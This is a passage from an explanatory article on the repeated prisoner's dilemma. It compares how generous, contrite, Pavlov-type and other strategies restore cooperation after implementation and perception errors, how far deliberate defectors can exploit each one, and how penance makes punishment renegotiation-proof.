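# Contrition, apology and the repair of cooperation after mistakes

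## How one mistake can end cooperation

Much cooperation rests on reciprocity, in which each party helps because the other has helped before and will probably help again. Trading partners, colleagues and allied states cooperate this way, often without an enforceable contract. But if one party accidentally fails to do its share, the other may retaliate, the first may retaliate in turn, and the exchange can continue long after the accident. Game theorists, biologists and psychologists have studied several ways to stop this cycle, such as overlooking the offence, accepting punishment for it, apologising or paying compensation. Each can be judged by whether it restores cooperation quickly and whether someone who defects on purpose can use it to get away with more.

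### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives R (the reward). If both defect, each receives P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Theorists usually add that 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. The examples below use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the most common values in the literature according to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*.

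In a single round, defecting is better whatever the partner does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Some models use a simpler version, the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up an amount c so that the partner gains a larger amount b. Each player gets b − c if both cooperate and zero if both defect.

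Repeating the game changes the players' incentives, because a partner can reward or punish a move in later rounds. After each round, another follows with probability w, the continuation probability. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the average length of such a game as 1/(1 − w) rounds, which is ten rounds when w = 0.9. Because the next round may not happen, a payoff in that round counts for w times its face value, so w also serves as a discount factor.

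### Tit-for-tat and its failure

In tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Anatol Rapoport submitted it to both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which had 14 and 63 entries, and it won both. Tit-for-tat protects cooperation because a partner who always defects scores less than one who always cooperates. With w = 0.9, a player who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner expects 3 points a round for ten rounds, or 30 in total. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 14.

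How much Axelrod's tournaments prove is open to dispute. Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman reanalysed the first one in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015) and concluded that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion of success and the payoffs. The programs in the tournaments also made no mistakes, which matters more for the repair of cooperation.

Suppose that A and B both play tit-for-tat, and that A defects by accident in round 3.

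| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | C | D (error) | C | D | C | D |
| B's move | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| A's payoff | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B's payoff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In round 4, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. They then swap roles every round for the rest of the game. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, although both have followed their rule since the accident.

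Only another error can end the alternating defections. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both return to cooperation. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both defect from then on and earn 1 point each a round. With errors equally likely in every move, a pair of tit-for-tat players spends a quarter of a very long game in mutual cooperation, half in alternating defections and a quarter in mutual defection. The average payoff is therefore (R + S + T + P)/4, or 2.25. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) gives the same figure for the infinitely repeated game.

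The error rate does not appear in that formula. Rarer errors delay the first breakdown, but they also delay accidental repairs, so the long-run average stays the same. The rate matters in a short game, however. If each move goes wrong one time in a hundred, two tit-for-tat players cooperate for about fifty rounds before the first accident, and many relationships end sooner.

### Two kinds of error

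A's accident in round 3 was an implementation error. A meant to cooperate but defected, and both players saw the defection. A player who means to defect can also cooperate by accident, though some models leave this out. For example, *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a study of cooperation through reputation, assumes that intended defections always succeed but that intended cooperation sometimes fails, such as when a player lacks resources.

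In a perception error, a player makes the intended move but the partner misreads it. Suppose A cooperates in round 3 and B mistakes this for a defection. B defects in round 4, believing it is justified. A sees an unprovoked defection and defects in return in round 5. The moves alternate as before, but now the players have different records of what happened, and each believes the other defected first.

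Implementation errors and perception errors do the same damage between two tit-for-tat players, but implementation errors are much easier to repair because the offender usually knows that something went wrong and can make amends. After a perception error, neither player knows that there is anything to make amends for.

Real incidents can involve both a mistake and a deliberate response to it. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) retell an example from Wu and Axelrod in which a South Korean airliner strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake. Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard, and Cold War tensions then rose sharply for a short time.

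### Generosity, contrition and Pavlov

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, distinguish three remedies for such errors.

A generous tit-for-tat player always returns cooperation but retaliates against only some defections. For the payoffs used here, Boerlijst and colleagues give the rule as forgiving one defection in three. Between two such players, an accidental defection leads to two more on average before one of them forgives. This holds regardless of who made the error or whether anyone noticed it.

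Contrition makes the offender responsible for repairing cooperation. Under a strategy called contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects by mistake accepts one defection in return without retaliating. The defections then stop, provided that the offender knows about the mistake.

Instead of copying the other player, a player using win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move if it earned T or R and changes it if it earned P or S. It therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, traces what happens after an accidental defection between two Pavlov players. The offender earned 5, so it defects again, and the victim earned 0, so it switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the same sequence restores cooperation after a misread move.

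Two Pavlov players restore cooperation quickly, but they lose 5 points between them to the accident and the round of mutual defection, compared with an average of 3 for two generous players. This repair also depends on the players moving at the same time. Neill found that when they move in turn, one error sends two Pavlov players into a six-move cycle that never returns to steady cooperation.

### What a deliberate defector can take

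A constant defector can exploit a generous player more than an ordinary tit-for-tat player. Against tit-for-tat, the defector wins only the first round, and then both players get 1 point a round. A player who forgives a third of defections gets 0 in a third of the rounds and 1 in the rest, an average of 0.67. The defector gets 5 in those same rounds and 1 in the rest, an average of 2.33. That is more than three times the generous player's average, and slightly more than two tit-for-tat players each average against each other in a long game with errors.

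The defector would still earn more by cooperating, which brings 3 points a round, and this limits the abuse. If the player forgave half of all defections, constant defection would also earn 3, and with any more forgiveness it would earn more than cooperation. Occasional deliberate defection becomes profitable at a lower level of forgiveness, once the player forgives more than a third of defections. A single defection gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3). If the defector then goes back to cooperating, retaliation by the player takes away 3 points. At one-third forgiveness, the player retaliates two times in three, so the expected loss is also 2 points and the defector only breaks even in a long game.

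Predictable forgiveness is easier to abuse than random forgiveness. Tit-for-two-tats, which *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes as a more tolerant relative of tit-for-tat, retaliates only after two defections in a row. A partner who defects every other round is never punished and averages 4 points per round, while the tolerant player averages 1.5. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by forgiving at random, so a partner cannot know in advance which defections will go unpunished.

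Imhof and colleagues offer some evidence of how this trade-off affects whole populations. They computed how often a population of 10,000 players would use each of five strategies over the long run, if successful strategies spread and new ones appeared occasionally. The players played a donation game whose benefit was one and a half times its cost. When generous tit-for-tat forgave one defection in ten, the population used it 63% of the time. When it forgave one in three, the population used it about 4% of the time and constant defection 95%. At that rate of forgiveness, with this benefit and cost, a constant defector earns exactly as much from a generous player as a cooperator does.

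Pavlov also does badly against defectors. Against a constant defector, a Pavlov player alternates between cooperating and defecting, averaging 0.5 points per round. The defector averages 3, the same as each player would get from mutual cooperation. A player can also defect for just two rounds, scoring 5 and then 1, after which the Pavlov player cooperates again. The total of 6 points is the same as for two rounds of mutual cooperation, but most of it comes in the first round. Boerlijst and colleagues accordingly find that at T = 5 Pavlov is no longer an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can invade once the whole population uses it.

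The case for Pavlov is stronger when cooperation brings a larger benefit relative to its cost. In calculations by Imhof and colleagues, Pavlov took over completely once the benefit was three times the cost. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) adds that Pavlov players exploit unconditional cooperators, which keeps those cooperators from spreading and then letting defectors in. But this also means that a Pavlov player who defects by accident against a partner who never retaliates keeps defecting, so cooperation does not recover.

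### An experiment with people

The results of a computer simulation depend on which strategies the programmer includes, so simulations cannot settle how people respond to generosity. Van Lange and colleagues therefore tested this with 205 participants and analysed the data from 184 of them. In each of 53 rounds, a participant decided how many of ten coins to give to a partner. A coin was worth half a guilder to its owner and a whole guilder to the partner, so giving reduced the participant's own earnings but raised the pair's total.

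The partner was in fact a computer program. It gave 6 coins in the first round and then followed one of two rules: give back exactly what the participant gave last time (tit-for-tat), or give one coin more. In three of the four conditions, the computer removed two coins from a choice every sixth round, eight times in all. It reduced both sides' choices in one condition, only the participant's in another, and only the partner's in the third. Participants in these conditions knew that changes could happen, but not when one had affected the partner's choice. These were implementation errors, in which the recipient saw how many coins were given but not how many were intended.

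| Average coins the participant chose to give | No errors | Errors on both sides | Participant's choices only | Partner's choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat partner | 7.63 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 4.60 |
| Partner who gives one coin more | 6.77 | 6.81 | 6.57 | 6.30 |

Errors sharply reduced giving when the partner played strict tit-for-tat, but had no significant effect when the partner added a coin. Without errors, the two rules did not differ significantly. Errors also led participants to rate the strict partner as less kind and more selfish, but hardly changed their ratings of the generous one. The partner earned about the same under both rules.

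This is good evidence on speed but weaker evidence on whether people exploit generosity. The money was hypothetical, and the incentive was a raffle for book tokens. An earlier study by the same researchers, which mixed harmful errors with helpful ones, did not find that the generous partner drew more cooperation than the strict one. One extra coin in ten is also a small favour, so there was little to exploit. Van Lange and colleagues expect exploitation where most people are trying to beat their partners, and they doubt that generosity helps when errors are so frequent that good intentions no longer show.

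### Cheap talk and costly signals

The generous partner forgave without knowing whether a poor gift was an accident. An apology could supply that information, if the victim had a reason to believe it. A player who defects by accident can apologise, but so can a fake apologiser, who defects on purpose, apologises to win forgiveness, and defects again. If an apology requires no sacrifice and binds nobody, both kinds of player will offer one, and the victim learns nothing from it. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk.

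A costly signal is an act worth its cost to one kind of sender but not to another. An apology separates reliable players from exploiters if it costs less than a reliable player gains from forgiveness but more than an exploiter does.

Suppose the victim will defect for the rest of the game unless the offender apologises. Without forgiveness, either kind of offender can expect 1 point a round. A reliable player who wins forgiveness earns 3 a round, a gain of 2 in every remaining round. If w = 0.9 and there is another round to come, the total gain is 20 points on average. An exploiter who wins forgiveness defects at once and earns 5 instead of 1, a gain of 4, after which the victim stops cooperating again. The points from the original defection do not affect the comparison, because the offender keeps them either way.

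Any cost between 4 and 20 points therefore distinguishes the reliable player from the exploiter, because only the reliable player will pay it. The exploiter can't profit by apologising repeatedly either, since each apology costs more than the 4 points it brings in. Apology payments in models of broken agreements are costs of this kind that go to the victim.

Whether such a signal can distinguish the two players depends on how long the relationship is likely to last. At w = 0.5, the reliable player can expect only two more rounds and gains 4 points from forgiveness. The exploiter gains the same amount, so a signal that requires giving up enough points to deter the exploiter would also deter the reliable player.

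## Contrite tit-for-tat, a strategy that accepts punishment for its own errors

In contrite tit-for-tat, a player who has defected without cause cooperates in the next round while the victim defects. The offender can thus earn forgiveness without sending any message. The economist Robert Sugden proposed the strategy in his 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. In *Reciprocity*, a chapter of the book's later edition, Sugden (2005) imagines an English and an American academic who have exchanged houses for a visit. Each would like to throw a party on the last night and leave the other with the cigarette burns and beer stains.

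Suppose an English and an American academic exchange houses every year, and one year the English academic throws a party that damages the American's house. Under contrite tit-for-tat, the American may hold one party in return. The English academic must accept the damage without throwing another party, and then they are even. Under ordinary tit-for-tat, the English academic would retaliate for the American's party, because a tit-for-tat player treats a punishment like any other defection.

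### How standing works

Contrite players tell punishments from offences by keeping a mark for each player, called standing, which is either good or bad. Both players begin in good standing. Boerlijst and colleagues give the rules for updating it after each round:

- A player who cooperates is in good standing, whatever happened before.
- A player who defects keeps a good standing if it was in good standing and its partner was in bad standing. The defection then counts as a justified punishment.
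- Any other defection puts the player in bad standing.

A contrite player defects when its own standing is good and its partner's is bad. Otherwise it cooperates, even when both players are in bad standing.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | D (error) | C | C | C |
| B's move | C | D | C | C |
| A's standing after the round | bad | good | good | good |
| B's standing after the round | good | good | good | good |
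| A's payoff | 5 (T) | 0 (S) | 3 (R) | 3 (R) |
| B's payoff | 0 (S) | 5 (T) | 3 (R) | 3 (R) |

In round 2, B defects to punish A, and A cooperates because it is in bad standing. B's defection was justified, so B remains in good standing and A has no reason to retaliate. Both cooperate again in round 3.

When one of two contrite players defects by accident, each scores 5 points over two rounds (5 in one and 0 in the other) instead of the 6 that mutual cooperation would have brought. The pair loses 2 points in total, compared with an average of 3 for two generous players and 5 for two Pavlov players. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, two contrite players average about 2.98 points each per round over a long game, while two tit-for-tat players average 2.25.

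A second error can delay the repair. *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments* (Gevers, 2020) describes the strategy as having three states, called content, provoked and contrite. A contrite player becomes content again only after it has actually cooperated. If A means to cooperate in round 2 but defects again by accident, it remains contrite. B then punishes it again in round 3, and the repair takes one extra round.

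If A is contrite and B plays ordinary tit-for-tat, cooperation recovers from A's accidental defections but not from B's. When A defects by accident, B copies the defection, A accepts this and cooperates, and B returns to cooperation in the following round. When B defects by accident, A punishes it once, and B copies the punishment one round later instead of accepting it. A treats this as a new, unjustified defection and punishes it too, so the two keep alternating defections as a pair of tit-for-tat players would.

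### Why deliberate defection does not pay

A contrite player punishes accidental and deliberate defections in the same way. It therefore doesn't have to judge whether the offender is sincere, as a victim must after an apology. Whether the strategy deters deliberate defection then depends on the size of the punishment.

A player can try to exploit a contrite partner by defecting, accepting the punishment to recover its good standing, and then defecting again. It alternates between earning T (5 points) and S (0 points), so it averages 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. The partner also averages 2.5, because it earns 5 points each time it punishes. Against tit-for-two-tats, a player that defects every other round averages 4 points a round.

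A player that always defects is in bad standing after the first round. A contrite partner then punishes it for as long as it defects, so it earns no more than it would against tit-for-tat.

These averages treat all rounds as equally valuable, but the gain from a defection comes before the punishment, and the game may end in between. With w as the chance of another round, defecting once and then accepting the punishment is worth T + wS over two rounds. Cooperating in both is worth R + wR. From the third round on, the two courses bring the same payoffs. Defecting does not pay when R + wR is larger, which means

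w > (T − R)/(R − S).

With the usual payoffs, a player gains by defecting against a contrite partner when the chance of another round is below 2/3, even though the partner is certain to punish the defection if the game continues.

The offender must also be willing to accept the punishment. A player in bad standing expects its partner to defect in the next round. If it cooperates, it gets S now and R in the round after. If it defects, it gets P now, remains in bad standing, and has to accept the punishment one round later to regain cooperation, which brings S. Accepting at once is better when S + wR is larger than P + wS, or

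w > (P − S)/(R − S).

This threshold is 1/3. It is the same for a player who never intends to accept the punishment, because that player is choosing between receiving P in every round and receiving S once, then R in every later round.

With the usual payoffs, then, a game long enough to deter deliberate defection is also long enough to give a player who defects by accident a reason to accept punishment. This is not true of every prisoner's dilemma. If the sucker's payoff is −3 instead of 0 and w = 0.6, deliberate defection still lowers a player's expected total. But a player who has defected by accident can expect only 1.5 points in total if it accepts the punishment (−3 at once and 3 in each later round), and 2.5 if it goes on defecting. Two players with no wish to exploit each other would then stop cooperating after the first accident, because the punishment is too harsh to be worth accepting.

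In the donation game, a player who defects saves the cost of cooperating, c, whether its partner cooperates or defects. It loses the benefit, b, when its partner defects. Both thresholds are therefore c/b. If b is three times c, contrition works whenever the chance of another round is above one in three.

Contrition does not require a longer relationship than tit-for-tat. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, restates a theorem that, in games without errors, a player facing a tit-for-tat partner can do no better than play tit-for-tat when w is at least (T − R)/(T − P) and at least (T − R)/(R − S). With the usual payoffs these are 1/2 and 2/3, so tit-for-tat requires a w of at least 2/3, the same as contrite tit-for-tat.

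### Why errors make stability possible

A strategy that deters exploiters can still become less common as more harmless strategies spread. In a population of tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes, an unconditional cooperator earns as much as everyone else. Such cooperators can therefore multiply by chance, and once there are enough of them, constant defectors can prosper. More generally, selection cannot favour either of two strategies that differ only in how they respond to events that never happen, because both earn the same.

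The anthropologist Robert Boyd shows that mistakes remove this difficulty. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), he proves that when players always have some chance of erring, a strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Any sequence can now occur by accident, so a player who would respond badly to it will sometimes do worse as a result. Boyd finds that two strategies meet this condition, a modified tit-for-tat and constant defection.

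After a partner's accidental defection, an ordinary tit-for-tat player retaliates and starts a long exchange of defections. The player would earn more by letting the defection pass if w, the probability of another round, is above 2/3. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that tit-for-tat is never an evolutionarily stable strategy.

They use a method based on Sugden's proof to check contrite tit-for-tat and several other strategies. If a player's partner follows the strategy being tested, the partner's next move is fixed, so the player's own choice determines the next combination of moves and standings. Because the number of combinations is finite, every line of play must eventually repeat one. They can therefore add up the discounted payoffs along each line and see whether departing from the strategy would ever give the player a higher total.

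Under contrite tit-for-tat, when both players have the same standing, defecting brings T now and a punishment later, so the 2/3 threshold for w applies. When only the player's own standing is bad, the player must choose whether to accept punishment, and the threshold is 1/3. When only the partner's standing is bad, the player earns more by punishing than by forgiving. Boerlijst and colleagues describe contrite tit-for-tat as always evolutionarily stable, but they mostly consider values of w close to 1. At w = 0.5 and with the usual payoffs, a deliberate defector could invade.

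Constant defection is also stable, so stability does not explain how contrite players could become common. Small groups of them can spread if they meet each other often enough. With w = 0.9, a contrite player expects 9 points from a constant defector and 30 from another contrite player, while defectors expect 10 points from each other. A few contrite players among many defectors therefore outscore the defectors if more than one in 21 of the contrite players' games is with another contrite player. Players who forgive a third of defections need more than one game in six, and Pavlov players more than about one in five, because they score less against constant defectors.

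### Tournament results

Wu and Axelrod tested these remedies among the entries to Axelrod's second tournament, which were programs written for a game without errors. Axelrod (1993), in *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)*, describes a program that runs all 63 entries with an adjustable amount of noise. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) have since reproduced the original tournament in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*.

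Wu and Axelrod combined tournaments with theoretical analysis and an ecological simulation, in which successful strategies become more common and unsuccessful ones disappear. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat was even more effective against players who had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without risking exploitation. Pavlov was not robust, and Axelrod later added that a more generous version of Pavlov also did badly against the same strategies.

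The earlier example of a contrite player with a tit-for-tat partner suggests why adaptation matters. A program written for a world without errors usually does not recognise its own mistake or accept punishment for it. A generous player can end the resulting retaliation whoever started it, but a contrite player can end only retaliation that it started itself. As programs written for an error-free world disappear, contrite players meet more partners who make amends for their own errors, and generosity then mainly benefits defectors.

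In a student project at Delft University of Technology, Gevers found that contrite strategies were the most successful when errors were frequent or there were more potential defectors. Generous strategies did well in harsh environments, where survival took more energy or a defecting partner caused greater losses. The players moved around a 50-by-50 grid, gained or lost energy in each game, died when it ran out and reproduced when they had enough. Up to one move in ten went wrong. The players could meet a different neighbour each round, so this is only indirect evidence about two partners who stay together.

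Both results depend on which strategies the researchers included. Axelrod acknowledges this weakness and recommends letting new strategies arise by mutation, as Boerlijst and colleagues had done.

### Simulations with new strategies

Each strategy in the 1997 simulations consisted of eight probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of moves and standings that can occur. The possible strategies included 256 that never randomise. A new strategy appeared about once every hundred time steps, successful strategies grew at the expense of others, and any strategy that fell below a thousandth of the population died out. One move in a thousand went wrong. The simulations ran for a million steps, or longer if the population had not settled.

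One of the main competitors was a strategy called Remorse. A Remorse player cooperates if it is in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects. If one of two Remorse players defects by accident, it cooperates in the next round while its partner defects to punish it, as under contrite tit-for-tat. In the round after that, both defect, because neither is in bad standing and they have not both just cooperated. This puts both in bad standing, so they return to cooperation one round later. The pair loses 6 points in total, compared with 2 under contrite tit-for-tat.

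Boerlijst and colleagues started 100 runs from a population of constant defectors for each of two values of T, keeping R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Where the runs ended | T = 5.5 | T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures resembling contrite tit-for-tat | 68 | 63 |
| Pure contrite tit-for-tat | 11 | 8 |
| Mixtures resembling Remorse | 15 | 0 |
| Pure Remorse | 6 | 0 |
| Mixtures resembling Pavlov | 0 | 17 |
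| Pure Pavlov | 0 | 3 |
| Weakling or mixtures resembling it | 0 | 9 |

Constant defection did not last in any of these runs, although it is evolutionarily stable by the formal definition. Under that definition, invaders are too rare to meet each other, but new strategies in the simulation started with a small share of the population and gained a little from playing against themselves.

Contrite tit-for-tat or something close to it prevailed in 79 runs at the higher temptation and 71 at the lower. However, it has no advantage over Remorse when the two start with equal shares, because both earn the same average payoff when they meet, 3R/7 + 2(S + T)/7, and each does better with its own kind. Boerlijst and colleagues attribute contrite tit-for-tat's greater success to the larger number of strategies that behave almost exactly like it and help it to reach a majority first.

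Which competitors remain depends on the temptation to defect, T. Remorse is evolutionarily stable only if T + wP is greater than R + wR, because otherwise a player gains by forgiving an offender and avoiding the later round of mutual defection. Pavlov is stable only if the inequality is reversed. Two Weakling players, who cooperate only when in bad standing, alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation and average just 2 points a round. Populations became stuck with Weakling only at the lower temptation.

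Contrition works best when the partner uses the same rules, and error-correcting strategies do not always correct errors when they play each other. If a Pavlov player defects by accident against a contrite player, it earns 5 and defects again, while the contrite player starts to punish. The Pavlov player then cooperates, but the contrite player punishes it for that round too. The Pavlov player earns 0 and switches back to defection just as the contrite player resumes cooperation. These three rounds repeat until another error ends the cycle. Over a very long game with rare errors, each player averages 2.33 points per round at T = 5.

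The results were even clearer when players moved in turn. Every simulation of this alternating game ended in mixtures resembling contrite tit-for-tat, and constant defection was the only other evolutionarily stable strategy. In all of these simulations, however, players knew each other's true standing.

### When the players disagree about what happened

Standing stops retaliation because both players agree on who is at fault. A perception error breaks this agreement. In the next example, both players use contrite tit-for-tat and neither defects by accident, but in round 2 A misreads B's cooperation as defection.

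| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| B's move | C | C (A sees D) | C | D | C | D |
| In bad standing according to A | nobody | B | nobody | B | nobody | B |
| In bad standing according to B | nobody | nobody | A | nobody | A | nobody |

In round 3, A punishes B for a defection that never took place. B sees an unjustified defection and punishes A in round 4. By A's record, B has already accepted its punishment, so A treats this as a new offence. The exchange continues in the same way, and each player averages 2.5 points a round. Two Remorse players average only 1.75 after a misread move.

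If A also misreads B's cooperation in round 3, A still considers B to be in bad standing, and B now considers A to be in bad standing. Both defect in round 4, each believing that its own defection is a justified punishment. Neither has reason to show contrition, so they keep defecting until one of them cooperates by accident.

If the victim misreads a defection as cooperation, they do not punish it, so no spiral starts and both players go on cooperating. But letting defections go unpunished weakens the deterrent. If partners recognise only a fraction q of defections, punishment in the donation game lowers a deliberate defector's expected payoff by wqb, so defecting is unprofitable as long as wqb > c. In a model of cooperation through reputation, *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) derives the corresponding condition qb > c for stable norms that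 rely on refusing to help. If b is twice c, observers must recognise more than half of all defections. If they do, the best of these norms still achieve full cooperation.

### Prudent Pavlov

Boerlijst and colleagues also propose Prudent Pavlov, a strategy that survives both kinds of error. It mostly behaves like Pavlov, but after any defection it returns to cooperation only when both players have defected for two rounds in a row. It counts these rounds by putting one of two labels on its own defections, and keeps no record of its partner's standing.

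Suppose again that A misreads B's cooperation in round 2. A defects in round 3 while B cooperates. B earns 0 and switches to defection. A continues to defect, so both defect in rounds 4 and 5. In round 6 both cooperate. They still disagree about who defected first, but two rounds of mutual defection are the signal to start again, and both players saw them. An accidental defection has the same consequences.

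The drawback of Prudent Pavlov is that cooperation breaks down for longer. The pair loses 9 points through one defection and two rounds of mutual defection, compared with 2 under contrite tit-for-tat. Constant defectors also gain more. A Prudent Pavlov player cooperates with a constant defector in every third round, which gives the defector an average of 2.33 points and the prudent player 0.67. The averages are the same when a generous player forgives a third of defections.

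| Strategy (both players) | Points the pair loses to one accidental defection | After one misread cooperation | A constant defector's long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 a round until another error | no recovery | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives one in three) | 3 on average | recovers | 2.33 |
| Pavlov | 5 | recovers | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | no recovery | 1 |
| Remorse | 6 | no recovery | 1 |
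| Prudent Pavlov | 9 | recovers | 2.33 |

None of the strategies in the table both recovers from a misread move and holds a constant defector to 1 point, because a player who misreads a move sees what looks like an unprovoked defection. If the player always requires amends for such defections, it cannot end the exchange of defections, but if it sometimes lets them pass without amends, a real defector can benefit.

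Prudent Pavlov is nevertheless evolutionarily stable if three rounds of mutual cooperation are worth more than one successful defection followed by two rounds of mutual defection, that is, if R + wR + w²R > T + wP + w²P. With the usual payoffs, this holds when w is above about 0.62. Ordinary Pavlov's single round of mutual defection is too small a punishment at these payoffs. Boerlijst and colleagues report that Prudent Pavlov, which exploits unconditional cooperators, also did well in their simulations, though they give no counts.

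### Why a record of recent moves is not enough

Boerlijst and colleagues explain why players using contrite tit-for-tat must keep track of standing, however many past moves they remember. Suppose that A and B have defected alternately for longer than either can remember, and that A defected in the last round. If A started the exchange, its latest defection was unjustified, and B should now punish it while A cooperates. If B started it, A's latest defection was a justified punishment, and both should now cooperate. The players remember the same moves in both cases, so they cannot tell from those moves which response is correct.

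Remembering the last hundred rounds is not enough, because the exchange can last longer than that. With standing, the players do not need to remember the whole exchange. They update one mark for each player after every round, and the marks keep the relevant information from moves they have forgotten. But if a mark is wrong because a player misread a move, the recent moves may not reveal the mistake.

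Axelrod reports that the philosopher Bernd Lahno proposed a different way of keeping count. A player using Lahno's Moderate Envy strategy defects whenever its partner has defected more often than it has. Without errors, this is identical to tit-for-tat. If A defects by accident, B defects once to even the count, and A does not retaliate because B is not ahead, so the effect is much like contrition. If a player misreads a move, however, the two players' counts differ by one, and each keeps trying to even a score that the other considers settled. Lahno also describes a version in which a player cooperates when its partner has got far ahead, to try to end apparently hopeless mutual defection. Axelrod leaves open whether this version would do well against a wide range of strategies.

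### Later error-correcting strategies

Later researchers have looked for ways to repair cooperation that do not require players to judge each other. In *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, a player uses tit-for-tat until it notices its own error. It then switches to anti-tit-for-tat, doing the opposite of its partner's last move.

Suppose that A uses this strategy and defects by accident while B cooperates. In the second round, A does the opposite of B's last move and defects again, while B retaliates. In the third, A again does the opposite of B's last move and cooperates, while B copies A's second defection. Both cooperate in the fourth round, and A can return to tit-for-tat. The repair takes one round more than under contrite tit-for-tat, and the pair loses 6 points instead of 2, but A needs to know only that it made a mistake and doesn't have to track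 B's standing or decide whether B's defections are justified.

The strategy also limits abuse, because a partner's deliberate defections do not trigger the switch to anti-tit-for-tat, and A answers them with ordinary tit-for-tat. A is more vulnerable after its own error, since a player who kept to anti-tit-for-tat would cooperate with a constant defector in every round. A therefore needs a way to switch back even if cooperation does not return. The paper reports that the complete rule is secure against repeated exploitation, but its main results assume that players see every move correctly. If A misreads B's cooperation as defection, neither player notices an error of its own, so both continue with ordinary tit-for-tat.

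*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) presents a strategy for games in which players take turns. The strategy recovers from an accidental defection in three rounds. The paper's main example uses a benefit three times the cost, a 5% error rate and games of 100 rounds. Results were very similar for error rates between 1% and 10% and games of 10 to 1,000 rounds. The paper also finds that a tit-for-tat player and a Pavlov player can correct errors with each other in this setting, though neither can do so with a player using its own strategy.

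## Penance in repeated games and why victims carry out the punishment

Contrite tit-for-tat players follow a fixed rule and never discuss it, but people, firms and governments can talk after a defection. The offender can propose that both sides forget the defection and carry on as before, which game theorists call renegotiation. If the victim also gains from renegotiating, the threat of punishment deters less.

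### Why a threat of mutual defection may fail

Suppose two players agree to cooperate until one defects, and then to defect for the rest of the game. With w = 0.9, the punishment leaves each with an expected 10 points from the next round on, while cooperation would bring each 30. The offender can therefore propose that they overlook the defection "just this once", in the words of *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin 1989). A victim who cares only about future points should agree. But a player who foresees this has no reason not to defect, and can make the same proposal after the next defection.

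Tit-for-tat has the same weakness, since in a long relationship both players gain if the victim leaves a defection unpunished. In *Keeping climate in check*, Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou conclude that tit-for-tat will not deter rational players who cannot commit themselves in advance.

The usual test of a threat in game theory is subgame perfection. A plan is subgame-perfect if no player can gain by departing from it alone, whatever has happened so far. Permanent mutual defection passes this test, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. But the test doesn't account for what the two players could gain by departing from the plan together.

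Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, therefore add a requirement to subgame perfection. A plan prescribes how play continues after each possible history. A subgame-perfect plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never both prefer the continuation it prescribes after one history to the continuation it prescribes after another. Permanent punishment fails this requirement because, after a defection, both players would rather have the cooperation that the plan prescribes when no one has defected.

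The requirement is weak because it compares a plan's possible futures only with each other. Two players who plan to defect in every round also satisfy it, since their plan contains only one future. Farrell and Maskin call a plan strongly renegotiation-proof if it meets this requirement and no other weakly renegotiation-proof plan would ever be better for both players.

### A punishment that benefits the victim

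In 1983 Farrell conjectured that renegotiation would destroy all cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that sufficiently patient players can still sustain cooperation with a punishment that always benefits the punisher. The reviewer of the 1989 journal version called Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong".

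Penance solves this problem by having the offender cooperate while the victim defects for a set number of rounds, after which both cooperate again. The victim earns T (5 points) in each round of penance and would earn only R (3 points) by waiving it, so the victim no longer agrees to forget the defection, though the offender would still like to.

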